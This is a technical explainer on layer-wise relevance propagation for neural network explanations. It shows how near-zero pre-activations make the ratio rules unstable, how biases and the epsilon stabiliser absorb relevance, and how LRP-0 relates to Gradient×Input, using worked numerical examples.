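# Division by Zero in Relevance Propagation: Why Ratio Rules Break and How They Are Stabilised

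## How relevance propagation shares out a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input, such as a pixel or a word, has a number. The number is positive if the input raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For images, the numbers usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, which now has a family of variants.

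LRP is appealing partly because it is fast, as an explanation takes one backward pass. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, reports 204 LRP explanations per second on the image classifier VGG-16. On the same network, it reports 5.8 per second for Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path of inputs, and 2.4 for occlusion, which reruns the network with each patch of the image covered in turn.

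Relevance propagation shares a neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to the neuron. Each input's share is its contribution divided by the total of all the contributions, multiplied by the neuron's score. This total can be zero or close to zero, and several of the later rules exist to handle that case.

### What a neuron computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Neuron j takes the activations a_i of the neurons in the layer below (in the first layer, the raw input values) and multiplies each by a weight w_ij, a number learned in training. The product is the contribution of input i to neuron j:

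z_ij = a_i · w_ij

The neuron then adds up its contributions, together with a bias b_j, a learned constant that does not depend on the input. The result is the pre-activation:

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

Finally, the activation function g turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, a_j = g(z_j). Most work on LRP concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Terms vary between papers. For example, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) calls z_ij the local pre-activation and z_j the global pre-activation.

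The relevance R_j of a neuron is the part of the network's output that the backward pass has assigned to it. At the output layer, this is the score being explained. For a classifier, that is the score of a single class before the softmax step turns scores into probabilities, and every other class starts with zero relevance. In an example from *Tutorial*, a guide to programming LRP (Montavon, 2016), VGG-16 gives a photograph of a castle a score of 11.029 for the class "castle", so the backward pass begins with a relevance of 11.029 at that output neuron and zero at the other 999.

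### Why a ratio

Sharing out a linear function's prediction among its inputs needs no special method. If f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b, the natural score for input i is the summand w_i x_i. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues prefer this score to the derivative of f with respect to x_i for three reasons. The summands add up to the output, apart from the bias; they depend on the input as well as the model; and their sign shows whether the input pushed the output up or down. The derivative is w_i for every input and has none of these properties.

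So for a linear function without a bias the contributions already are the decomposition. Division comes in because a neuron in the middle of a network has a relevance R_j that generally differs from its pre-activation z_j: the activation function has acted on z_j, and the layers above have scaled the result by weights of their own. The contributions add up to z_j, while the shares have to add up to R_j. Multiplying every contribution by R_j / z_j fixes the total and leaves the proportions alone. The share that neuron i receives from neuron j is then

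R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Since neuron i usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, it collects a share from each of them:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Bach and colleagues proposed this basic rule of LRP as a first possible choice. A 2019 overview of the method calls it LRP-0. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) calls it LRP_z, which is where the name "z-rule" comes from.

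Bach and colleagues give a fairly modest argument for extending the linear idea to non-linear neurons. They point out that ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, another common activation function, never decrease and are zero at zero, so the contributions remain a sensible measure of how much each input mattered relative to the others. This makes the ratio plausible, but they state explicitly that their constraints admit more than one solution.

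They also use a counterexample to show that it isn't enough for the scores to add up to the output. Suppose two inputs contribute 8 and −2 to an output of 6. Sharing the 6 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives 4.8 and 1.2. These add up to 6, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. LRP-0 gives 8 and −2. In general, under LRP-0, an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to z_j receives a share with the opposite sign to R_j.

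### Conservation

Conservation is the property that the relevance handed to a layer's inputs sums to the relevance that arrived at its outputs. The 2020 review compares it with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits: whatever flows into a neuron from above flows out to the neurons below. For LRP-0 in a layer without biases the proof takes two lines. Sum the rule over all inputs and swap the order of the sums:

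Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j

Without a bias, Σ_i z_ij is z_j itself, so the fraction equals 1 and

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j

Applying layer-wise conservation from the top layer to the bottom shows that the input scores sum to the network's output f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into a sum, lists this property among its axioms because it implies completeness, the requirement that the scores account for the whole prediction. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) concludes that each score can be read as the portion of the prediction that its input contributed.

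The proof requires only that z_j is not zero, and the size of z_j cancels out. A layer whose pre-activations are all 0.01 conserves relevance as exactly as one whose pre-activations are all 100, so a correct total does not show that the individual shares are reasonable.

### A small network, from output to input

This example uses a network without biases that has two inputs, x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 2, three hidden ReLU neurons, A, B and C, and one output neuron that sums their activations. The weights from x_1 to A, B and C are 3, −1 and 1, and those from x_2 are 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5. The forward pass runs as follows.

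| Hidden neuron | Contribution of x_1 | Contribution of x_2 | Pre-activation | Activation | Weight to output | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 8 − 2 + 0 = 6, and the backward pass starts with a relevance of 6. Neuron A receives 8/6 of it, which is 8. B receives −2/6, which is −2, and C receives nothing. The three shares add up to 6.

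One layer further down, A splits its 8 in the ratio 3 to 1, so x_1 gets 6 and x_2 gets 2. B has a relevance of −2 and a pre-activation of 2. Its share for x_1 is (−1/2) · (−2) = 1 and its share for x_2 is (3/2) · (−2) = −3. The positive share for x_1 makes sense on inspection: x_1 held B down, and B lowers the output. C has no relevance to pass on. The totals are

R_1 = 6 + 1 = 7

R_2 = 2 − 3 = −1

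and they sum to 6, as conservation requires.

Software does the same arithmetic in a different order. Montavon splits the work for each layer into four steps: compute every z_j; divide to get s_j = R_j / z_j; carry the quotients back through the weights, c_i = Σ_j w_ij · s_j; and multiply by the activation, R_i = a_i · c_i. Here the quotients are 2 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The third step gives c_1 = 3·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 7 and c_2 = 0.5·2 + 1.5·(−1) = −0.5, and multiplying by the inputs 1 and 2 gives 7 and −1 again. Each neuron requires one division, and the result is used to calculate the relevance of all its inputs.

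A second check comes from calculus. Near this input A and B are active and C is off, so the network computes

2 · (3x_1 + 0.5x_2) − (−x_1 + 1.5x_2) = 7x_1 − 0.5x_2

The derivatives are 7 and −0.5, the same values as c_1 and c_2. This match does not depend on the chosen weights. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the ratio rule amounts to backpropagating derivatives, with the ratio g(z_j) / z_j in place of the derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU neuron, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 when z_j is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network with only ReLU activations, using LRP-0 in every layer therefore gives each input multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to that input, a method known as Gradient×Input.

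### What a bias absorbs

Most trained networks do have biases, and then the total changes. The contributions now sum to z_j − b_j, while the denominator is still z_j, so the shares that neuron j hands down sum to

Σ_i R_(i←j) = R_j · (z_j − b_j) / z_j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

Bach and colleagues describe the missing part as relevance that the bias absorbs. If b_j and z_j have opposite signs, the factor exceeds 1 and the bias adds relevance instead.

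Many papers treat the bias as an extra input with a constant activation of 1 and weight b_j. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) explains, this extra neuron appears only in the denominator during the backward pass, so the share of relevance it would receive, b_j / z_j, is lost.

Adding a bias of 1 to neuron A in the worked network raises its pre-activation from 4 to 5, its contribution to the output from 8 to 10, and the output from 6 to 8. A's relevance is now 10, and the inputs receive 3/5 and 1/5 of it, which is 6 and 2, the same amounts as before. The inputs' total relevances are therefore still 7 and −1, which sum to 6, while the output is 8. The missing 2 is the amount the bias added to the output, a bias of 1 times a weight of 2. With a bias of −1, the output falls to 4 but the inputs still receive 7 and −1, so their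 sum is 2 too high.

Bach and colleagues allow, but do not require, spreading the bias's share over the inputs, which closes the gap. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes that conservation also holds if the propagation rule leaves out the biases and divides by the sum of the contributions alone. The choice affects the scores, as the example with a bias of 1 shows.

| Treatment of the bias | R_1 | R_2 | Sum (output = 8) |
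|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator, its portion unassigned | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| In the denominator, its portion split equally between the inputs | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Left out of the denominator | 8.5 | −0.5 | 8 |

Both repairs restore the sum by assigning x_1 and x_2 relevance that comes from neither of them, and the equal split also hides the fact that x_2 lowered the score. Leaving the bias out of the denominator also changes which neurons can cause division by zero. A neuron with contributions of 3 and −3 and a bias of 1 is active, with z_j = 1, but its contributions sum to zero. It is usually simplest to keep the bias in the denominator and report its portion separately, so that 7 − 1 + 2 = 8.

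Relevance can also be lost when a rule adds a small constant, called a stabiliser, to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The shares then sum to less than R_j, and in the total this loss looks the same as the loss to the bias. However, the bias is a learned part of the network and added b_j to the pre-activation, whereas the stabiliser exists only in the backward pass and its portion corresponds to nothing that the network computed. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) gives two conditions for exact conservation. The rule must not dissipate relevance, and the biases must contribute nothing. Training the model with its biases at zero meets the second condition, and any relevance that a stabilised version of LRP-0 then loses is due to the stabiliser.

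In the worked network, every pre-activation was at least 2 in absolute value, and no share was more than one and a half times the relevance it came from. The division is safe only while the pre-activation z_j is well away from zero, which the rule does not guarantee. A pre-activation is a sum of positive and negative contributions, and these can nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3.00 and −2.99 leave a denominator of 0.01, which turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 300 and −299.

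## What happens when the pre-activation is near zero

When Bach and colleagues proposed LRP-0, they noted that the formula needs adapting for a zero denominator, and they listed as a drawback that the shares can take unbounded values when z_j is small. How much harm this does depends on where neuron j got its relevance. In one common kind of network, the small divisor cancels out of the result.

### Three ways to get a small divisor

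When all of a neuron's inputs are zero, as when a filter covers a black patch of an image, every contribution is zero. Without a bias, z_j is also zero, so the rule gives each input 0/0 of the relevance, and the contributions provide no proportions for dividing it. With a nonzero bias, z_j equals b_j, so LRP-0 gives each input exactly zero and the bias absorbs all the relevance.

Contributions can also cancel exactly, as 3.00 and −3.00 do. Shares proportional to them always sum to zero, so they cannot conserve relevance if R_j is 1. More precise arithmetic would not resolve this conflict between proportionality and conservation.

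A sum of many weighted activations is rarely exactly zero, so near-cancellation is the case to expect in practice. From here on, the running example is the neuron introduced above, which has contributions of 3.00 and −2.99 and no bias, and whose relevance of 1 became shares of 300 and −299. Near-cancellation can happen wherever a network adds signed numbers, including where the branches of a residual network meet.

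| Contributions | z_j | R_j / z_j for R_j = 1 | Shares a computer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | infinity | not a number, not a number |
| 3.00 and −3.00 | 0 | infinity | infinity, minus infinity |
| 3.00 and −2.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 300, −299 |

The table assumes that the software divides before multiplying. Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, 1/0 gives infinity, while 0/0 and 0 times infinity both give NaN ("not a number").

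### How infinities and NaNs spread

The backward pass adds up the shares that a neuron collects from the layer above, so a single NaN or infinity spreads to the layers below. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself a NaN. Infinity plus a finite number is infinity, and infinity minus infinity is a NaN. Even an input connected to the faulty neuron by a weight of zero is affected, because zero times infinity is a NaN.

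In a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every input, one NaN among the quotients turns the relevance of the entire layer below into NaN, and then that of every pixel. In a convolutional layer, where each neuron receives only a small patch, NaNs spread more slowly. With 3 × 3 filters, a NaN at one neuron spreads to a 3 × 3 patch one layer down, 5 × 5 after two layers and 7 × 7 after three.

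These failures are easy to notice because the heatmap comes out blank or has a hole in it. But near-cancellation produces ordinary finite numbers, so the heatmap can still look like an explanation. Scaling makes this worse. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value before colouring it. If that value is 300, a pixel with a relevance of 1 is scaled to about 0.003 and looks as if it had no relevance.

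### The amplification factor

Checking conservation does not reveal the problem, because 300 − 299 = 1. A more useful number is the amplification factor, which is the sum of the absolute contributions divided by the absolute value of the denominator:

Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j|

In the example, the absolute values of the shares add up to (3.00 + 2.99) / 0.01 = 599 times the neuron's relevance. Without a bias, this factor is 1 if all the contributions have the same sign, and 2 if the contributions are −1 and 3.

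The factor also roughly indicates how sensitive the shares are to small changes. If R_j stays at 1 and the second contribution changes from −2.99 to −3.01, the pre-activation goes from 0.01 to −0.01 and the shares become −300 and 301. A change of less than one percent in one contribution thus reverses the sign of both shares, which remain large.

A bias can also cause amplification. If the −2.99 were a bias, the only input would contribute 3.00 and receive 300, while the bias would receive −299. A conservation check on the inputs alone would detect this, because the input's share would be 300 instead of 1.

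Factors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose the inputs that received 300 and −299 are themselves neurons, each with contributions of 3.00 and −2.99 from its own separate inputs. The next layer down receives 90,000, −89,700, −89,700 and 89,401. These numbers still sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 358,801, which is 599². Koenen and Wright warn that in very deep models this build-up can push relevances towards the limits of floating-point representation. In this example, the second layer already overflows in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest share would overflow after 16 layers, but conservation would fail much sooner. After three layers the largest share is 27 million, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 2 apart, so a total of 1 is lost in rounding.

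The product of the factors is a worst case. If the two neurons shared the same two inputs and each had contributions of 3.00 and −2.99, one input would receive 90,000 − 89,700 = 300 and the other −89,700 + 89,401 = −299, so the second layer would add no amplification.

### When the small divisor cancels

So far we have assumed a relevance of 1. In a real backward pass, a neuron's relevance comes from the layers above, and under LRP-0 it depends on the neuron's own activation. A neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 has a ReLU activation of 0.01, so it contributes little to the next layer and receives little relevance back.

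The exact relation takes a few lines to derive. Consider a network with ReLU activations in the hidden layers, a linear output neuron, and LRP-0 in every layer with the bias in the denominator. The claim is that every neuron's relevance has the form

R_j = a_j · c_j

where c_j is a finite coefficient that involves no division. At the output neuron this holds with c = 1, because its relevance is its own value. Now assume it holds for all the neurons j in some layer. The quotient that neuron j passes down is

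R_j / z_j = (a_j / z_j) · c_j

If the neuron is active, a_j equals z_j and the quotient is c_j. If z_j is negative, a_j is zero and so is the quotient. Input i therefore collects

R_i = Σ_j a_i · w_ij · c_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · c_j

with the sum running over the active neurons only. This is again the activation a_i times a finite coefficient, c_i = Σ_j w_ij · c_j, so the claim holds for every layer down to the input. The recursion for c_i is also the chain rule of calculus, which makes c_i the derivative of the output with respect to a_i. At the input layer this gives Gradient×Input, the match already seen in the worked network.

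In the running example, the activation is 0.01, so the neuron's relevance is 0.01 · c_j. If the output rises by 1 for each unit of the neuron's activation, then c_j = 1, the relevance is 0.01, and the shares are 3.00 and −2.99. The amplification factor is still 599, but it multiplies a relevance of 0.01. For the relevance to be 1, c_j would have to be 100, and the shares of 300 and −299 would then reflect the output's real sensitivity to the neuron. The two-layer example needs even more extreme values, because a neuron with an activation of 0.01 can contribute 3.00 to the next layer only through a weight of 300.

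Two papers proved in 2016 that Gradient×Input and LRP-0 are equivalent. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) followed a share of relevance through two consecutive layers. The activation of the neuron in between appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels. They conclude that Gradient×Input gives exactly the result that a stabilised LRP-0 approaches as its stabiliser shrinks to zero, without any numerical instability. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave a proof by induction that also covers max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations.

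*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the later version of Shrikumar and colleagues' work, describes the two methods as equivalent "within a scaling factor". Such a factor appears if the backward pass starts from a value other than the output neuron's pre-activation. For example, starting with a relevance of 1 at an output whose pre-activation is 0.01 makes every input's score 100 times larger than under Gradient×Input. The factor is the same for all inputs, so a heatmap scaled by its own maximum looks the same.

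### What prevents the cancellation

The derivation relies on a_j / z_j staying finite as z_j approaches zero. It does for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, because both functions are zero at zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that the ratio for such functions tends to the derivative at zero, and concludes that the ratio cannot become arbitrarily large there even without a stabiliser.

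The sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, equals 0.5 at zero, so the problem may return. The values below compare the ratio with the derivative that Gradient×Input uses.

| Activation function | Value at z = 0.01 | Ratio a / z | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5025 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU | 0.698 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

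At z = −0.01 the sigmoid's ratio is about −49.7, so its sign flips as z passes through zero, although the activation hardly changes. Such a neuron has a sizeable activation and receives sizeable relevance, but the rule divides that relevance by a number close to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that LRP with a stabiliser failed to produce meaningful maps for small sigmoid and softplus convolutional networks tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and that the scores concentrated on a few pixels. The paper suggests the exploding ratio as the cause but calls this speculation, though the arithmetic makes it likely.

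If the network uses a sigmoid only as its last step, Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem simply by starting from the linear value just before it, so that relevance and pre-activation are again equal.

Biases are a less obvious obstacle, because the derivation requires the bias in the denominator so that an active neuron's divisor equals its activation. If a neuron has contributions of 3.00 and −2.99, a bias of 1 and a coefficient c_j of 1, its activation and relevance are both 1.01. Dividing by the pre-activation of 1.01 gives shares of 3.00 and −2.99, and the remaining 1.00 goes to the bias. Dividing by the sum of the contributions alone, which is 0.01, gives shares of 303 and −301.99. This conserves relevance exactly but reintroduces the amplification.

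Spreading the bias's portion equally over the inputs also conserves relevance, but it can cause instability one layer further down. Suppose an output neuron has two inputs that contribute 0.01 and 2.01 and a bias of 1.98, so that its pre-activation and relevance are both 4. Under LRP-0 the weaker input receives a relevance of 0.01. An equal split of the bias's portion adds 0.99, which raises it to 1. If this input is the neuron with contributions of 3.00 and −2.99, connected through a weight of 1, it passes down shares of 300 and −299, as in the running example. Without the equal split, the shares would be 3.00 and −2.99. In a network with biases, both of these repairs to conservation can therefore create instability that LRP-0 would otherwise avoid.

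The equal split is one case of a more general problem. LRP-0 can safely be used below a layer with a different rule as long as that rule gives neuron j a relevance that shrinks in proportion to its activation. The result is then no longer Gradient×Input, but R_j / z_j stays finite. Some rules lack this property, such as the alpha-beta rule, which normalises positive and negative contributions separately. If neuron j makes the only negative contribution to a neuron above it, it receives the entire negative part of that neuron's relevance, however small the contribution was. LRP-0 in the next layer down then divides this relevance by the pre-activation z_j, which greatly amplifies it when z_j is near zero.

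In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, a neuron with z_j = 0 has zero activation and therefore zero relevance, so each of its inputs should receive zero from it. But a program that computes R_j / z_j directly evaluates 0/0 and gets a NaN, which can ruin the whole heatmap even though the neuron had no part in the prediction. Backpropagating derivatives avoids this because software assigns ReLU a fixed derivative at zero, usually 0.

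Rounding can also cause errors if the backward pass recomputes the pre-activations. In 32-bit arithmetic, adjacent numbers near 3 are about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ apart. Adding the same contributions in a different order can therefore change a pre-activation of 10⁻⁶ by about a quarter, so the activation stored in the forward pass no longer cancels the recomputed value exactly.

### Where the noise in LRP-0 maps comes from

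LRP-0 has a reputation for noisy heatmaps, and small denominators are the usual explanation. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, write that the stabiliser prevents near-zero pre-activations from inflating relevance, and then that LRP-0 reduces to something like Gradient×Input in ReLU networks such as theirs. When a ReLU network uses LRP-0 in every layer and includes the biases in the denominator, LRP-0 is equivalent to Gradient×Input because the denominators cancel. Small denominators therefore can't explain the noise in such a network, which must come from the gradient or the input.

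Their measurements fit this account. They trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic behaviour, and compared explanation methods at 500 points. The correlation between Gradient×Input and LRP with a stabiliser of 0.1 was 0.95, or 0.90 ignoring signs. If small pre-activations had been inflating the scores in this network, a stabiliser of that size should have made more of a difference. However, a network with three inputs is a very small test and provides only weak evidence about image classifiers.

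Gradients can be noisy even without division by z_j. Koenen and Wright point out that neural networks are highly non-linear, so their derivatives can fluctuate strongly or change abruptly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that all the gradient-based methods it tested were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, which gave heatmaps with high-frequency noise. The paper classes Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, although it uses no ratio rule. In very deep networks, the gradient can vary almost like random noise between similar inputs, which is called gradient shattering. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) describes LRP with a stabiliser as similar to Gradient×Input, and describes a rule that normalises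 positive contributions separately as less visually noisy and more robust to shattering.

The input, the other factor in Gradient×Input, also adds noise. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on MNIST and added increasing amounts of random noise to the images. The plain gradient had a noisy background even on clean images but stayed fairly stable as the noise increased. The LRP-0 maps were very crisp on clean images and got worse with more noise. They were crisp partly because the background is black, so the input there is zero and the relevance must be zero too.

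Their theoretical argument also suggests why near-cancellation might be common in a well-trained network. Data usually contain distracting signals, and a good set of weights has to cancel them out. Suppose one input carries the signal plus a distractor and another carries the distractor alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal. With a signal of 0.01 and a distractor of 2.99, the contributions are 3.00 and −2.99. The neuron correctly outputs 0.01, and LRP-0 with c_j = 1 correctly gives the two terms of the sum as scores. But those scores mostly reflect the size of the distractor, and they will change with it from image to image even if the signal and the output do not. Kindermans and colleagues accept LRP-0 as a valid decomposition of the network's function, but object that it treats the data as if they contained no noise or distractors.

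These other sources of noise matter for judging a demonstration by Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), whose *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* proposes a rule without small divisors. They argue that near-zero denominators in LRP-0 amplify the scores of surrounding pixels in both directions until the scores are no longer representative. To show this, they trained a network with three dense layers of 256, 128 and 10 neurons on a modified version of MNIST, with images of 50 × 50 pixels and an uneven grey background. Its accuracy was 0.925 on the training data and 0.91 on the validation data. They displayed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of pixels ranked by LRP-0 relevance, and judged these pixels not very relevant to the digit. They showed the same kind of masks for two ImageNet photographs, using VGG16 with pre-trained weights, and called the results "quite disappointing".

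The visual evidence shows that LRP-0 gave poor maps for these images, but it cannot show on its own that small denominators were the cause. The grey background removes the zeros that kept Kindermans and colleagues' maps crisp, so Gradient×Input could well look poor on the same digits. VGG16 uses ReLU and max-pooling, which the equivalence between LRP-0 and Gradient×Input covers.

Nyiri and Gibaru write LRP-0 with only the weighted inputs in the denominator, without the bias, which gives their explanation some support. If their code does the same, the divisor no longer equals the activation of an active neuron, and small denominators can distort the relevance scores in both networks. Running Gradient×Input and two versions of LRP-0, one with the bias in the denominator and one without, on the same images would separate the gradient's noise from noise caused by the division.

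## The epsilon rule: adding a constant to the denominator

The most direct remedy for a denominator near zero is to move it away from zero. Bach and colleagues did this with a stabiliser ε that they fix in advance. It increases the absolute value of the denominator whichever sign the pre-activation has:

R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j  if z_j ≥ 0

R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j − ε) · R_j  if z_j < 0

This is the epsilon rule, or LRP-ε. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes it as a common choice for linear layers.

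In both cases the absolute value of the denominator is |z_j| + ε. All of a neuron's shares have this denominator, so the stabiliser multiplies each LRP-0 share by the same factor, |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε). This changes how much relevance the neuron passes down but not the proportions in which its inputs receive it. In the running example, the proportions stay at 3.00 to −2.99 for every value of ε.

### Why the constant needs a sign

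Some presentations of the rule omit the sign and add ε to every pre-activation. This moves the division by zero to z_j = −ε instead of removing it. With ε = 0.01, for example, a neuron with contributions of 2.99 and −3.00 has a pre-activation of −0.01 and a denominator of exactly zero.

Adding the constant also makes the shares larger for neurons close to that point. Suppose contributions of 2.989 and −3.000 give a pre-activation of −0.011. For a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives shares of about −272 and 273. Adding 0.01 changes the denominator to −0.001 and the shares to −2,989 and 3,000. Subtracting 0.01, as the signed rule does here, changes the denominator to −0.021 and the shares to about −142 and 143.

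The unsigned form does little harm in a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule throughout, because a hidden neuron with a negative pre-activation has zero activation and receives no relevance. The remaining danger is a 0/0 when the pre-activation is exactly −ε. But neurons with negative pre-activations do carry relevance elsewhere, such as in networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, in layers without an activation function, and at the output when the score is negative.

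The case z_j = 0 needs similar care. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, write the rule in one line, with the denominator z_j + ε · sign(z_j). *X-REFINE* (2026), which uses relevance scores to prune the inputs and layers of a network for wireless channel estimation, uses the same form. The usual sign function is 0 at zero, so a literal implementation adds nothing when z_j = 0, and the denominator remains zero.

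The definition by cases avoids this by grouping zero with the positive values. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a modified sign function that is +1 at zero. A value of −1 would also prevent the division by zero, so the choice of +1 is partly a convention. However, +1 suits ReLU networks, whose active neurons approach zero from above. The choice matters only when the contributions cancel exactly and the neuron has relevance to share. For contributions of 3.00 and −3.00 and ε = 0.01, +1 gives shares of 300 and −300, and −1 gives the reverse.

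### A bound on the shares

Since the denominator is at least ε in absolute value, no input can receive more than a fixed multiple of the neuron's relevance:

|z_ij| / (|z_j| + ε) ≤ |z_ij| / ε

The two sides are equal only when z_j = 0. Summing over the inputs shows that the amplification factor is at most Σ_i |z_ij| / ε. The table applies the rule to the running example.

| ε | Denominator | Shares | Sum of shares | Amplification factor |
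|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 0.01 | 300, −299 | 1.00 | 599 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 150, −149.5 | 0.50 | 299.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 27.3, −27.2 | 0.09 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.97, −2.96 | 0.01 | 5.9 |

The shares become moderate only when almost none of the relevance is left. Reducing the larger share to 1 requires an ε of 2.99, and the neuron then passes on only a third of one percent of its relevance. Increasing ε shrinks the shares and their sum by the same factor, so the absolute values of the shares always add up to 599 times the relevance passed on.

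The bound is useful only if ε is large enough relative to the contributions. A neuron with contributions of 300 and −299 has a pre-activation of 1, which is not especially small, but its amplification factor under LRP-0 is also 599. A stabiliser of 0.1 reduces it only to 545. The epsilon rule limits the effect of small denominators, but very large contributions that cancel can still produce large shares whatever the size of the denominator.

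The shares also still depend on the sign of z_j. With ε = 0.1, changing the second contribution from −2.99 to −3.01 changes the shares from 27.3 and −27.2 to −27.3 and 27.4. The shares no longer grow without limit as z_j approaches zero, but if R_j stays fixed, they still jump from one sign to the other when z_j crosses zero.

### The relevance that the stabiliser absorbs

For a neuron without a bias, the contributions sum to z_j, so the shares sum to

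Σ_i R_(i←j) = R_j · |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε)

The stabiliser absorbs the rest:

R_j · ε / (|z_j| + ε)

The epsilon rule keeps the shares proportional to the contributions but does not conserve relevance. The absorbed fraction is 1/2 when |z_j| equals ε, about 1/11 when |z_j| is ten times ε, and 1 when the contributions cancel exactly.

Xiong and colleagues sum this expression over all the neurons of a layer without biases and conclude that conservation is exact only if the sum is zero or the method explicitly accounts for it. Some papers, such as *X-REFINE*, omit this qualification. *X-REFINE* states that total relevance is the same at every layer, then gives the epsilon rule for computing it. But the epsilon rule conserves relevance only approximately, and only while ε is small compared with the pre-activations.

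With a bias in the denominator, a second portion goes missing. Bach and colleagues give the sum of the shares as

R_j · (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε))  if z_j ≥ 0

R_j · (1 − (b_j − ε) / (z_j − ε))  if z_j < 0

The missing amount has two parts, one due to the bias and one due to the stabiliser. The stabiliser's part has the same formula as before, except that z_j now includes the bias. The bias's part is its LRP-0 value, b_j / z_j, reduced by the same factor as the shares.

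Suppose the running example has a bias of 1, so that its pre-activation is 1.01, and let ε be 0.1. A relevance of 1 then splits as follows.

| Recipient | Portion |
|---|---|
| First input | 2.703 |
| Second input | −2.694 |
| Bias | 0.901 |
| Stabiliser | 0.090 |

The inputs together receive only 0.009 of relevance, and the bias receives ten times as much as the stabiliser. If a program reports only that 99 percent of the relevance is missing, a reader might wrongly attribute the whole loss to the stabiliser.

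The two portions can also cancel. If the contributions sum to 1.1 and the bias is −0.1, the pre-activation is 1. With ε = 0.1 the denominator is 1.1, and the shares sum to exactly R_j. The bias adds 9 percent of the relevance and the stabiliser removes 9 percent, so a conservation check passes despite both effects.

Bach and colleagues left the stabiliser out of their MNIST experiments because, they report, stabilisers make relevance leak between layers, particularly when the class being explained is not the digit in the image. The leak may be worse in that case because the score for a wrong class often combines strong evidence for and against that class, so the total is small compared with the relevances that make it up.

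### Why a layer's total can rise

The stabiliser always reduces the absolute value of the relevance that an individual neuron passes down, at least when there is no bias. The total over a layer need not shrink. It is

Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j · |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε)

and the factor differs from neuron to neuron. If some relevances are negative, the total depends on which neurons lose the most.

In this example, two neurons without biases have relevances of 5 and −4, so the total relevance before the propagation step is 1. The table shows what happens with ε = 0.1 if one neuron has a pre-activation of 10 and the other 0.1.

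| Pre-activations | Passed down by the first | Passed down by the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.1 | 4.95 | −2.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 2.50 | −3.96 | −1.46 |

In the first row, the stabiliser absorbs half of the negative relevance and hardly any of the positive, so the total almost triples. In the second row, the total changes sign. The change in a layer's total is therefore a poor measure of how much relevance the stabiliser absorbs. The absolute values of the absorbed portions add up to 2.05 in the first row and 2.54 in the second.

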